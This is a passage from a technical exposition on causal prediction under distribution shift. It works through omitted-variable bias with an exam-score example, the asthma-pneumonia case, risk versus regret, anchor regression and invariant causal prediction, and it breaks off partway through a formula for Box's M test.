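The protection holds only if funding accounts for the whole correlation between X and U, and the effect of funding on U stays the same. If good teachers also inspire students to study longer, X and U are correlated even among schools with equal funding, and some of the bias comes back. If a state spends its money on buildings, so that funding does half as much for teaching, the correct coefficient of W is 0.5. Peters and colleagues warn more generally that a set of features with an indirect cause in place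 of a direct one may not give invariant predictions.

The table shows the best coefficients in each arrangement when one thing changes. A variable's "own variance" is the part of its variance that doesn't come from the other variables in the arrangement.

| What changes | Common cause (X = U + η), slope of X | Mediator (U = X + η), slope of X | Funding recorded, slopes of X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
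| Nothing (training) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| X's own variance rises from 1 to 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| U's own variance rises from 1 to 4 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| The effect of U on X, X on U, or W on U halves | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

In the third row, the coefficients in the mediator and funding cases stay the same, but the risk rises from 2 to 5, as it did when U was unrelated to X.

Adding an observed cause of X, instead of a cause of U, doesn't help in the same way. Let Z be the library's opening hours, which affect only how long students study, and let X = Z + U + η with all variances equal to 1. The best coefficients are then 1.5 for X and −0.5 for Z. Z has a negative weight because, among students who study equally long, those with longer library hours are less likely to owe their study time to a good teacher. Including Z lowers the training risk from 1.67 to 1.5, but the best coefficients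 still depend on the variance of η. When Var(η) rises to 4, they become 1.2 and −0.2.

### What stays invariant when parents are hidden

Borriero and colleagues generalize these cases. Their first proposition covers hidden parents that are mediators or independent sources of variation, with no hidden common causes. The proof replaces each hidden parent with its own equation and averages over what is left. Y then depends on its observed parents and the observed parents of its hidden parents. Given this enlarged set, the distribution of Y is invariant as long as nothing intervenes on Y or the hidden variables. In the exam example, the enlarged set is X alone when teaching is a mediator, and X and W when funding drives teaching. A variable that acts only through a hidden mediator gets the product of the two coefficients along its path. In one of their simulations, these are 2 and 2.1, so the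 variable has a coefficient of 4.2 even though it isn't a direct cause.

The second proposition allows hidden common causes, as long as their contribution to Y adds to that of the observed parents. In that case only a weaker property holds, which Peters and colleagues introduced as weak invariance. The equation for Y and the distribution of its error are the same in every environment, but the error may depend on the observed parents. A further proposition extends this to hidden variables that are mediators as well as common causes, if their effect on Y is linear.

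A relation can be weakly invariant even when the distribution of Y given X changes. In the common-cause example, Y − βX = U + ε, which has variance 2 whether η has variance 1 or 4, so weak invariance holds. But among students with X = 2, the average of U + ε is 1 in one school and 0.4 in the other. Weak invariance therefore implies that the true-coefficient predictor has the same risk in both schools, but it implies nothing about the risk of the short predictor.

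Borriero and colleagues also prove a negative result for a general form of the library example. When a hidden common cause of X and Y is deleted from a causal graph, one convention puts a two-headed arrow between X and Y to mark it. The other draws an arrow from Z to Y, as though opening hours affected scores directly. Both graphs imply the same statistical independences, but an equation with Z as a parent isn't even weakly invariant, because the coefficients of X and Z change with the variance of η. The equation that uses X alone, with its causal coefficient, is weakly invariant. An algorithm that returns the second kind of graph can therefore name a variable as a cause even though its coefficient won't carry over to a new environment.

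Borriero and colleagues find β using instrumental variables, which affect X and have no other connection with Y. Opening hours are an instrument here, and dividing their covariance with Y, which is 1, by their covariance with X, also 1, gives β. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, use differences between environments instead. They show that even with a hidden common cause, the average of X(Y − βX) is the same in every environment if the interventions only add something to the features that is uncorrelated with the existing noise. In the common-cause example, this average is 1 in both schools. As Var(η) goes from 1 to 4, the average of XY rises from 3 to 6 and the average of X² rises from 2 to 5. The ratio of these increases is 3/3 = 1, which is β, although the regressions in the two schools gave 1.5 and 1.2. The method fails if a new school changes how strongly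 teaching affects study time, because that change is not additive.

Borriero and colleagues also hid a cause in real data, from an experiment that measured 11 biochemical agents in cells. They compared a baseline condition with one in which a reagent had raised the activity of an agent called PKC, and looked for the parents of two others, P38 and Erk. Their search returned Jnk, PKC and Akt. When they treated Jnk as unobserved, PKC and Akt were no longer enough for invariance. They then assumed that Jnk was a common cause of PKC and P38, used four other agents as instruments, and found that PKC and Akt satisfied the weaker condition. The loss of invariance fits the theory if Jnk is a common cause, because dropping a mediator should have left invariance intact. But the reagent condition also involved a general intervention on the cells. If that intervention acted on Jnk directly, invariance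 would fail even if Jnk were a mediator.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

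Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project, 10.86% of whom had died, and it learned the same pattern. The records have 46 features, covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment patients received in hospital. Here asthma is X and intensive care is the omitted cause U, a mediator with a large protective effect.

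The omitted-variable formula shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma raises the risk of death by 6 percentage points at any level of care and that intensive care lowers it by 10. If 90% of asthmatic patients and 10% of non-asthmatic patients get intensive care, then δ = 0.8 and the apparent effect of asthma is 6 − 10 × 0.8 = −2 points. If non-asthmatic patients have a 12% risk without intensive care, the death rates are 9% for asthmatic patients and 11% for non-asthmatic patients.

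As in the other mediator cases, the model's predictions stay accurate if only the number of asthmatic patients changes. A hospital with three times as many of them would still have death rates of 9% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others, and a model trained elsewhere would predict both correctly. But a change in care policy would make the model's predictions wrong. If asthmatic patients got intensive care as rarely as the others, their death rate would be 17%, and if they got none it would be 18%, but the model would still predict 9%. With these numbers, asthma appears protective only while the share of patients who get intensive care is more than 60 percentage points higher among asthmatic patients than among the others.

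The project aimed to change the care policy. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send asthmatic patients home because the model rated them low-risk, but their risk was low because hospitals had been admitting them. The model accurately predicts risk under existing care. The admission decision depends on the risk if the patient isn't admitted, which Caruana and colleagues note is much higher for asthmatic patients.

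In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner. This is a second mediator, which a new admission rule probably wouldn't change. The apparent effect of asthma after a policy change therefore depends on which mediators the policy affects, and data from before the change can't settle this if the records include neither mediator.

The original project chose logistic regression over more accurate neural networks. The logistic model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its developers could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number. That change is an attempt to replace β + γδ with β, and the new number has to come from medical judgement because the records lack U. Deleting asthma from the features might not work, because asthma would then be another omitted parent, and part of its apparent effect could move to features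 correlated with it, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease.

Caruana and colleagues suspect that other terms in their model have the same problem. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The developers of the 1990s models rejected the neural networks mainly because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

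*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* finds that in pneumonia records from 1989, mortality jumps at particular levels of blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that can indicate kidney damage. Untreated risk probably rises smoothly, so the jumps suggest that doctors treated patients differently above and below a threshold. If so, a hospital that used a different threshold would have its jump at a different level, and a model trained on the 1989 records would misjudge the risk of patients between the two thresholds.

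## How the worst-case error grows with the correlation

The short predictor goes wrong when the relation between study and teaching changes, and its error depends on both the kind and the size of the change. In one case, the correlation changes while study and teaching each keep the same spread, as when a school stops giving its keenest students the best teachers. In the other, a school changes how long students study but leaves the teaching alone. Each case has a short formula for the risk, and a strong correlation in the training data affects the two risks differently.

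### When the correlation itself changes

Let r0 be the correlation between hours of study, X, and quality of teaching, U, in the training schools, and let r1 be their correlation in a new school. Both variables keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. By the omitted-variable formula the short predictor is (β + γr0)X, so its error is

Y − (β + γr0)X = γ(U − r0X) + ε.

In the new school the variance of U − r0X is 1 − 2r0r1 + r0², because X and U have variance 1 and covariance r1. The noise ε is independent of both, so the risk is

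Var(ε) + γ²(1 − 2r0r1 + r0²).

With r0 = 0.6 and everything else at its usual value of 1, the risk is 2.36 − 1.2r1. Each drop of 0.1 in the correlation r1 adds 0.12 to the risk.

| Correlation in the new school | Short predictor | True-coefficient predictor | Best possible from X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 (as in training) | 1.64 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
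| 0 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.6 | 3.08 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| −1 | 3.56 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The full-parent predictor has a risk of 1.00 in every row.

The true-coefficient predictor has a risk of Var(ε) + γ² whatever r1 is. The short predictor has a lower risk when 2r0r1 is larger than r0². For a positive r0, this means that the correlation keeps more than half of its training value (r1 > r0/2). This condition doesn't depend on β, γ or the noise. The importance of teaching, γ, affects only the size of the difference between the two risks. If γ is 2 instead of 1, the short predictor's risk rises from 3.56 in training to 6.44 in a school with no correlation, while the true-coefficient predictor's risk stays at 5.

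In a school with a negative correlation, even the true-coefficient predictor can do worse than guessing the average score for everybody. The risk of guessing the average is the variance of Y, 3 + 2r1. At r1 = −0.6 that is 1.8, compared with 2.00 for the true-coefficient predictor and 3.08 for the short one. Students who study more there tend to have worse teachers, which partly cancels the benefit of studying, so a forecast that rises by a full point for each unit of study rises too fast.

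### Whether stronger dependence means more risk

Which new schools are possible determines whether leaving out U does more harm when U is more strongly correlated with X in training.

If the correlation can take any value, the worst case is r1 = −1, where the part of the risk due to U is (1 + r0)². This always grows with r0. If the correlation can disappear but not reverse, the worst case is r1 = 0, where the part due to U is 1 + r0². This also grows with r0, but more slowly.

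Now suppose that the correlation can move by at most d. The worst case is r1 = r0 − d, and the part due to U becomes

1 − 2r0(r0 − d) + r0² = 1 − r0² + 2r0d.

The worst-case error rises until r0 = d and then falls. With a stronger training correlation, X predicts teaching better, which lowers the risk by r0². But the predictor also has a larger bias, which adds 2r0d to the worst-case risk when the correlation moves. The increase is larger than the reduction until r0 reaches 2d. Beyond 2d, the short predictor is better than the true-coefficient predictor even in its worst case.

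| Training correlation | Worst-case risk if the correlation can reach −1 | Worst-case risk if it can move by at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.69 | 2.09 |
| 0.6 | 3.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.61 | 1.73 |

A correlation of 0.9 between a feature and a proxy for the missing cause therefore isn't enough to tell an analyst whether to worry. It may even be reassuring if it comes from something stable, such as the way a country trains its teachers, but if it comes from a policy that the next school may not have, it is a reason not to use the short predictor there.

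### Risk and regret

When r0 = 0, the formula gives a risk of 2 for every value of r1. An analyst who trains on schools with a teacher lottery gets the predictor X, and its risk is still 2 in a school where the correlation is 0.6. But invariance fails there, because students with X = 2 score 3.2 on average and the predictor forecasts 2. Part of the error can now be predicted from X, so a predictor fitted in that school would have a risk of 1.64.

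Regret measures this loss. It is a predictor's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that any predictor with the same features could have there. The best slope in the new school is β + γr1, with a risk of Var(ε) + γ²(1 − r1²). Subtracting this from the short predictor's risk leaves

γ²(r1 − r0)².

The noise cancels, so the regret depends only on the distance between the two correlations. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) shows more generally that, under squared error, the worst-case regret amounts to the worst-case squared distance from the true function, after allowing for what the class of models can't fit.

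Risk and regret can move in opposite directions. In the first table, when the correlation rises to 0.9, the short predictor's risk falls from 1.64 to 1.28, but its regret rises from 0 to 0.09. A school that checks only whether errors have increased would conclude that the predictor had improved, even though its slope was no longer optimal.

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret can also lead to different predictors. Suppose the correlation in a new school may be anything from 0 to 0.6. The true-coefficient predictor, X, has the lowest worst-case risk because it is the best predictor for the hardest school, where study and teaching are uncorrelated. Its regret is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.6. The predictor 1.3X never has a regret above 0.09, but its risk in the hardest school is 2.09.

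Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that this conflict can be severe. They construct two distributions, one noiseless and one very noisy. Minimising the worst-case risk favours the noisy distribution and gives a worst-case regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 when the worst-case regret is minimised instead. In another of their examples, the predictor with the smaller worst-case risk is arguably the right choice, and they don't conclude that regret is always the better target. Risk matters to a hospital that must keep every error below a fixed limit, while regret is more useful for finding out which hospital needs its own model.

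Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found that the intensive care datasets with the largest prediction errors were not necessarily those that had shifted most, because some datasets are harder to predict. So they also asked how many patients from the new hospital an analyst would need to train an equally accurate model there. Like regret, this measures the predictor against what is achievable at the same hospital.

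### When only the study hours shift

Suppose now that a new school changes how long its students study, by a campaign or a timetable, and does nothing to the teaching. Write

X = A + η,

where η is the ordinary variation in study hours, with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with U, and A is what the new school adds. A is independent of η, U and ε, and it is zero in the training schools. Let M = E[A²] be the size of the shift. If every student studies two units longer, M = 4, and M is also 4 if the school adds hours at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The setup excludes mediators, because the teaching would then respond to A.

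Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use this model with any number of features. Let ξ = γU + ε be the part of the score that doesn't come from X. The error of a predictor bX is (β − b)X + ξ, so its risk is

(β − b)²(Var(η) + M) + 2(β − b)Cov(η, ξ) + Var(ξ).

Kostin and colleagues call this the robust risk when M is an upper limit on the size of the shift. The risk never falls as M grows, so a shift of the maximum size is the worst case. Collecting the terms without M gives a form that is easier to read:

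training risk of bX + M(β − b)².

In the exam example, the short predictor is 1.6X, with a training risk of 1.64 and a coefficient that is 0.6 too high. Its risk is therefore 1.64 + 0.36M, which is 3.08 when M = 4. (The risk happens to be the same as when the correlation changes to −0.6.)

For a training correlation r, the risk is 2 − r² + r²M. For the same campaign, doubling r quadruples the last term, r²M. Doubling the number of hours the campaign adds also quadruples it, because M grows with the square of the hours added.

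| Training correlation | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 4.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 4.43 | 8.48 |

The true-coefficient predictor's risk stays at 2 because the shift doesn't change U. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) prove that this predictor's risk also stays constant with any number of features, provided that the model is linear and the shifts add to the features without acting directly on the outcome or the hidden causes.

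The short predictor's risk crosses 2 at M = 1 in every row. The difference between the two predictors' risks is r²(M − 1), so the correlation affects how much an analyst gains or loses but not which predictor is better. The threshold is the variance of X in training, which is 1 here, so a push of one training standard deviation reaches it. For smaller shifts, the short predictor is better, and a stronger correlation increases its advantage. For larger shifts, it is worse, and a stronger correlation widens the gap, which grows without limit as M grows. At M = 100 and r = 0.6 its risk is 37.64, whereas a change in the correlation alone could raise it to at most 3.56, because a correlation can't be below −1.

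### A predictor between the two

If the analyst knows β and can put a limit on M, neither predictor is the best choice. Minimising the risk over b gives

b = β + Cov(η, ξ)/(Var(η) + M),

which is 1 + 0.6/(1 + M) in the exam example. At M = 0 this is the short predictor, and as M grows it approaches the true coefficient. At M = 4 it is 1.12X, with a worst-case risk of 1.93.

| Predictor | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 9 | M = 25 |
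|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1.6X | 1.64 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 4.88 | 10.64 |
| In between, 1.12X | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| True-coefficient, X | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The improvement over the true coefficient is small, 0.07 in the worst case and 0.13 when nothing shifts. Most of the benefit comes from moving away from the short predictor.

When the in-between predictor is chosen for the right M, its worst-case risk is 2 − r²/(1 + M), which falls as the training correlation r rises. At M = 4, the risk is 1.93 when r = 0.6 and 1.84 when r = 0.9. So dependence between the missing cause and the features helps prediction when β is known and the limit on the shift is correct. The error in the earlier table grows because the short predictor is fitted as if nothing would change.

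Londschien (2026) derives the same kind of coefficient in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*. In the example, the feature and outcome share a hidden cause with variance 1, each has its own noise, and the feature also shifts between training environments with variance 1. Anchor regression uses a recorded source of the shifts, such as the school a student attends, and penalises errors that differ systematically between schools. If it has to protect against shifts with a mean square up to k times that in training, the best coefficient is β + 1/(2 + k). Least squares on the pooled data corresponds to k = 1 and gives β + 1/3.

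The protection makes the estimate less precise. By Londschien's formula, the sampling variance of the coefficient with n observations is about 0.56/n for least squares and approaches 2/n as k grows. Full protection therefore requires about 3.6 times as much data for the same precision as least squares.

The analyst must also choose the shape of the set of shifts. Another of Londschien's examples has two features. In 90% of the data the first feature shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second feature shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both, so anchor regression treats them alike. It needs k = 10 to cover the rare shift of 3. That setting also guards against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never occur in the training data, and it makes predictions less accurate in the common environments. Londschien's alternative penalises the average over only the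 worst tenth of the data, and it covers the rare shifts with k = 1.

### When the causal coefficient is the best choice

As the first section showed, the true-coefficient predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the environments include one where X is independent of U. Christiansen and colleagues prove this without assuming a linear equation. Let Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ contains the hidden cause and the noise. The risk of any other function g is

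E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

As long as no intervention acts on the hidden cause, Var(ξ) is the same in every environment and equals the risk of f. The first term can't be negative, so g can beat f only through the last term, which is negative when g makes good use of the association between X and ξ. An intervention that makes X independent of the hidden cause, such as a timetable that fixes study hours without regard to teaching, sets the last term to zero. In that environment g does no better than f, and f has the same risk in every environment.

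As M grows, the term 0.6/(1 + M) shrinks to zero, so the coefficient of the in-between predictor approaches the true one, which is the unique best choice when shifts are unbounded. But if every possible shift adds a limited amount to X and doesn't change how the hidden cause affects X, the causal function is generally not optimal. At M = 4, for example, 1.12X has a lower worst-case error than X.

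Christiansen and colleagues prove a limit on how much a better function can differ from f. If the worst-case risk of g is no higher than that of f, then in every environment the first term in the formula, the mean squared difference between f and g, can't exceed the gain from the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that gain is at most twice the standard deviation of ξ times the root mean squared difference between f and g. The mean squared difference is therefore at most 4Var(ξ). In the exam example this limit is 8, but the mean squared difference between X and 1.12X at M = 4 is only 0.07.

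A predictor that improves on f is still at least as good as f in the worst case if the real shifts are a subset of the planned ones, but it can be worse if they go beyond that set. In the exam example, a predictor designed for shifts up to M beats the true coefficient until the actual shift reaches 2M + 1. A predictor designed for 4 therefore does at least as well as the true coefficient up to 9, and the short predictor, designed for 0, does so up to 1. An analyst who underestimates the shift by half loses nothing relative to the true coefficient, and the table shows that the loss at M = 25 is still modest.

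Knowing β is not enough if the new school changes how the hidden cause affects X. In one model that Christiansen and colleagues study, the training data look the same whatever the spread of the hidden cause, but the spread matters once an intervention makes X depend only on that cause. They prove that any coefficient other than β can then be arbitrarily far from optimal for some model that fits the training data perfectly.

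### Why the training data may not reveal the causal coefficient

The in-between predictor and the true-coefficient predictor both require β. Suppose the analyst has data from one school and all the variables are Gaussian. However many students there are, the data contain only three relevant numbers: the variance of X (1), the covariance of X and Y (1.6), and the variance of Y (4.2). Each row of this table reproduces all three.

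| β | Cov(η, ξ) | Var(ξ) | Best coefficient for shifts up to M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 4.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.80 | 1.92 |

In the first row, study has no effect, and its whole association with scores comes from hidden causes. In the third row, there is no hidden dependence, and the short predictor is the causal one. An analyst with these data can compute the short predictor exactly but cannot tell which row is true.

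The analyst could settle the question by adding a second training school where study hours have shifted and comparing the schools as in the previous section. When there are several features, they must shift in every direction across the training schools. Kostin and colleagues prove that the data determine the causal coefficients only along the directions in which the training environments differ. For example, if the schools differ in how much they encourage study but not attendance, the analyst can learn the effect of study but not of attendance. The estimator of Berarducci and colleagues requires the same condition, which they note can easily fail when interventions affect only a few features.

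The comparison also goes wrong if something other than the features shifts. Berarducci and colleagues simulated data in which a hidden variable caused both one feature and the outcome, and the outcome caused a second feature. The second environment shifted both features and the outcome itself. The true causal coefficients were 1 and 0, but comparing the environments gave 0.44 and −0.92. The predictor with those coefficients is stable between the two environments, even though they aren't causal effects.

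Anchor regression assumes that future shifts will go only in directions that the training environments have covered. If so, the data are enough to find the best predictor, even when some causal coefficients remain unknown. Kostin and colleagues study what happens when shifts also go in other directions. They assume a limit on the size of the causal coefficients and look for the predictor with the lowest risk under the least favourable coefficients that fit the data.

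In the exam example with one training school, suppose that β could be anything from −2 to 2. The risk of bX is its training risk plus M(β − b)², so for a positive b the worst case is β = −2. At M = 4, the short predictor's risk is at most 53.5. The lowest worst-case risk is 20.2, which the analyst gets by setting b = 0 and ignoring study hours altogether. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictor gives no weight to new directions if the shifts there are large, and moves gradually towards least squares if they are small. Even this predictor's guaranteed risk grows in proportion to M.

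The price of this caution is high if the feared case is not the real one. If β is actually 1, the predictor that ignores study has a risk of 8.2 at M = 4, against 3.08 for the short predictor. A little outside knowledge changes the answer a great deal. An analyst who is sure that study doesn't lower scores can restrict β to between 0 and 2. The best choice is then b = 1, with a guaranteed risk of 6 instead of 20.2. (The next section covers other bounds, including ones for nonlinear models.)

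### Tests on gene expression data

Biologists can intervene on one gene at a time and measure how active the others are, which makes gene data a convenient test for these results. Kostin and colleagues used measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells. Researchers had suppressed different genes in different groups of these cells. Kostin and colleagues kept the 28 genes that were always active in cells without an intervention. They used each in turn as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as features. With so few features, the predictors almost certainly left out direct causes, though nobody knows which, and some of the features may have been effects of the outcome.

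Kostin and colleagues built three training sets for each outcome. Each combined 10,691 untouched cells with 20 cells that had one of the three feature genes suppressed. The test cells were either other cells with the same gene suppressed or cells with one of the other two feature genes suppressed. The second group represents a shift in a direction that the training data did not contain, and it made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test data. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by including only a chosen fraction of the suppressed cells, starting with those closest to the average of the untouched cells.

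The paper compares five methods: least squares, invariant causal prediction, anchor regression, DRIG (a relative of anchor regression that also uses changes in spread), and its own new predictor for unknown directions. When all the test cells had the familiar shift, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once some of the cells had a new kind of shift, both did worse than least squares. The error of the earlier invariance-based methods rose steeply as the shift got stronger, while the new predictor's error stayed fairly stable. The new predictor's lead grew with the share of new shifts.

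This ordering matches the theory. A method that protects against shifts in one direction need not do well in another, and the protection may have reduced its accuracy. But the comparison depends on the settings. Kostin and colleagues used a high protection strength of 50 for anchor regression and DRIG, and a weaker setting might have kept both closer to least squares. Their own predictor used a similarly strong penalty, so part of its stability probably comes from giving little weight to features that had not shifted in training.

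Berarducci and colleagues ran a larger test on a different line of human cells. They chose ten highly active genes and predicted one from the other nine. Their training data were 11,485 cells without interventions and 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. Their method, causal regularisation, starts from least squares and moves towards a model that predicts equally well in both groups. They chose how far to move by cross-validation. They tested causal regularisation and least squares on 417 interventions that were not in the training data.

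With all the training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of these environments. Most of the differences were small, and causal regularisation made larger gains in a minority of environments. Berarducci and colleagues explain the result by noting that many test environments resembled the pooled training data. Most of the 417 interventions were on genes outside the ten, so they may have shifted the features only a little. If so, the test is like the exam example, where the short predictor is better as long as the shift is below the training variance.

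With only 100 training cells from each group, the result reversed, and least squares was better in 95 of the 417 environments. The environments were the same, so a change in the shifts can't explain this. With few cells, the least-squares coefficients were imprecise, and using the differences between the groups reduced some of the largest errors. Which method does better on real data therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the shift. The risk formulas assume unlimited data, so they omit the effect of the amount of training data.

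## Detecting a missing cause and bounding its effect

Analysts seldom know whether their list of causes is complete. With data from several environments, they can check whether the relation between the features and the outcome is stable across them, because a missing cause often makes it unstable. If the check is inconclusive, they can assume a limit on how strong a missing cause could be and calculate how much it could add to the error.

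### How invariant causal prediction works

The full set of parents has a stable relation to the outcome, so a set of features whose relation to the outcome changes between environments can't be the full set of parents. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, therefore tests every subset of the features, including the empty one, to see whether the same coefficients and error variance fit every environment. For each subset, the faster of its two versions fits one regression to the pooled data. It then compares the errors in each environment with the errors in all the others, using one test for their average and one for their variance. If either differs by more than chance would explain, the method rejects the subset. It returns only the features that appear in every subset it did not reject.

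Take the two schools from the common-cause example, where X = U + η and the variance of η is 1 in school A and 4 in school B. If the analyst has recorded both causes and has plenty of data, the tests come out like this:

| Features in the set | School A | School B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 6 | variance of Y is 9 | reject |
| X | slope 1.5, error variance 1.5 | slope 1.2, error variance 1.8 | reject |
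| U | slope 2, error variance 2 | slope 2, error variance 5 | reject |
| X and U | slopes 1 and 1, error variance 1 | slopes 1 and 1, error variance 1 | accept |

The method returns X and U. Suppose the data also include the score each student reports in a survey. The set with X, U and the reported score also passes, because students misreport in the same way in both schools. No other set with the reported score passes. The reported score is an effect of Y, and intersecting the two accepted sets removes it.

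The guarantee follows from this last step. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable set, the true set of parents passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, the intersection contains only true parents. This holds even if the tests are bad at rejecting the wrong sets. In simulations with no hidden variables, the method returned a false cause at most about 5% of the time, while the error rate of every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings.

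### What a missing parent does to the output

If nobody recorded U, the analyst can test only four sets: the empty set, X, the reported score, and X with the reported score. The method rejects all four, so its output is empty. It rejects X, which is a real cause, because the slope is 1.5 in one school and 1.2 in the other.

An empty output doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the data. If the two schools have the same distribution of scores, the method accepts the empty set, which makes the intersection of the accepted sets empty. The intersection can also be empty because the accepted sets have no variable in common. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) give examples in *Invariant Ancestry Search*. A simple one is two schools that differ only in their library's opening hours, Z. Let X = Z + η, with U unrelated to both. Then Z alone gives a stable prediction of scores, and so does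 X alone, so the method accepts both sets and their intersection is empty.

Only rejection of every set of features is a warning, so the individual tests are worth checking as well as the final list. Peters and colleagues used this check in their study of yeast genes, making no prediction for a gene unless at least one set fitted with a p-value above 0.1. Lowering this cutoff to 0.01 raised the number of predicted cause-and-effect pairs from 8 to 21, but the number of correct ones rose only from 6 to 9.

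A missing parent can also make the method return the wrong variable. Suppose the schools still differ only in opening hours, but good teachers also inspire students to study, so that X = Z + U + η. All the variances are 1, except that Z has a variance of 4 in the second school. The slope of X alone is 1.33 in the first school and 1.17 in the second, so the method rejects X. Z alone passes, with a slope of 1 and an error variance of 6 in both schools. X and Z together also pass, with coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. Z is the only variable in both accepted sets, so the method returns opening hours, which affect scores only through study, and leaves out study.

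Peters and colleagues prove that this error is limited. Even with hidden variables, the features in every stable set are ancestors of the outcome, meaning direct or indirect causes, as long as no effects cancel out by coincidence. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018) suggest counting an ancestor as a correct finding, and say that hidden variables reduce detection power. Counting ancestors is reasonable for someone looking for ways to raise scores, since longer opening hours would do so. It is less useful to someone who wants a predictor, because X and Z together are stable between these two schools, but their coefficients change if the variance of η changes.

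Mogensen and colleagues get longer lists by changing the last step. They look for the smallest stable sets, those that stop being stable if any feature is removed, and take their union instead of the intersection. In the library example without the hidden common cause, this returns both X and Z. The union also contains only ancestors, even with hidden variables, as long as the tests reliably reject unstable sets. On the yeast data, 7 of the 23 pairs found by the new method were correct, compared with 6 of 8 for the original. Neither method helps if no set of recorded features is stable, which Mogensen and colleagues note can happen when every feature shares a hidden cause with the outcome.

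Rejecting every set does not prove that a parent is missing. Pfister and colleagues expect every set to be rejected if something intervenes on the outcome directly, for example if one school marks more leniently. Fitting a straight line to a curved relation can also cause this. So can a harmless omitted cause that varies more in one school, because the error variance then differs between schools.

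### Why passing proves little

X passes the test if U is unrelated to X or is a mediator, as long as the distribution of U given X is the same in every training school. But the test covers only the training schools, so it can't rule out a new school that has worse teachers or assigns teachers by lottery.

A hidden common cause also goes undetected if its relation to X is the same in every training school. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that attendance raises scores by one point per unit and is unrelated to study and teaching. The training schools differ only in their attendance rules, and the correlation between X and U is 0.6 in all of them. Attendance alone passes the test, and so do attendance and X together, with a coefficient of 1.6 for X. The method correctly returns attendance. An analyst who wants accurate predictions will prefer the larger set, because it also passes and has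 a much smaller error. But in a school with a teacher lottery, that set's coefficient for X is 0.6 too high.

In that example, the training schools never changed study hours, so their data could not show whether the coefficient on study hours would hold. Mogensen and colleagues give the general condition for the original method to return every parent when nothing is hidden. For each parent, the environments must either affect that parent directly or affect another ancestor of the outcome that the parent influences.

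Small samples make it even easier for a set of predictors to pass. Suppose an analyst compares the slopes of 1.5 in school A and 1.2 in school B, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The analyst needs about 100 students per school for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the variance of η in school B is 1.2 instead of 4, the slopes are 1.5 and 1.45, and the analyst needs about 5,500 per school. With too little data, more sets pass, so their intersection shrinks and the list of causes becomes more cautious. But someone who picks a predictor from among the sets that passed has more bad ones to choose from.

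Many sets of features can pass on a single dataset. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools to predict who would get a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived farther away. Of 8,192 sets of features, 1,565 passed, and at most one of these can be the exact set of direct causes. Only two features had an effect clearly different from zero across all the sets that passed: the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree.

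### Comparing the errors of several outcomes

Borriero and colleagues designed a test for one or more Gaussian outcomes. For each set of features, they fit a regression in each environment and calculate the covariance matrix of its errors. With exam scores in two subjects, this matrix contains the error variance for each subject and the covariance between them. A standard procedure called Box's M test then compares the matrices, using

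M = (n − k) log|Σ| − Σₑ (nₑ − 1) log|Σₑ|,

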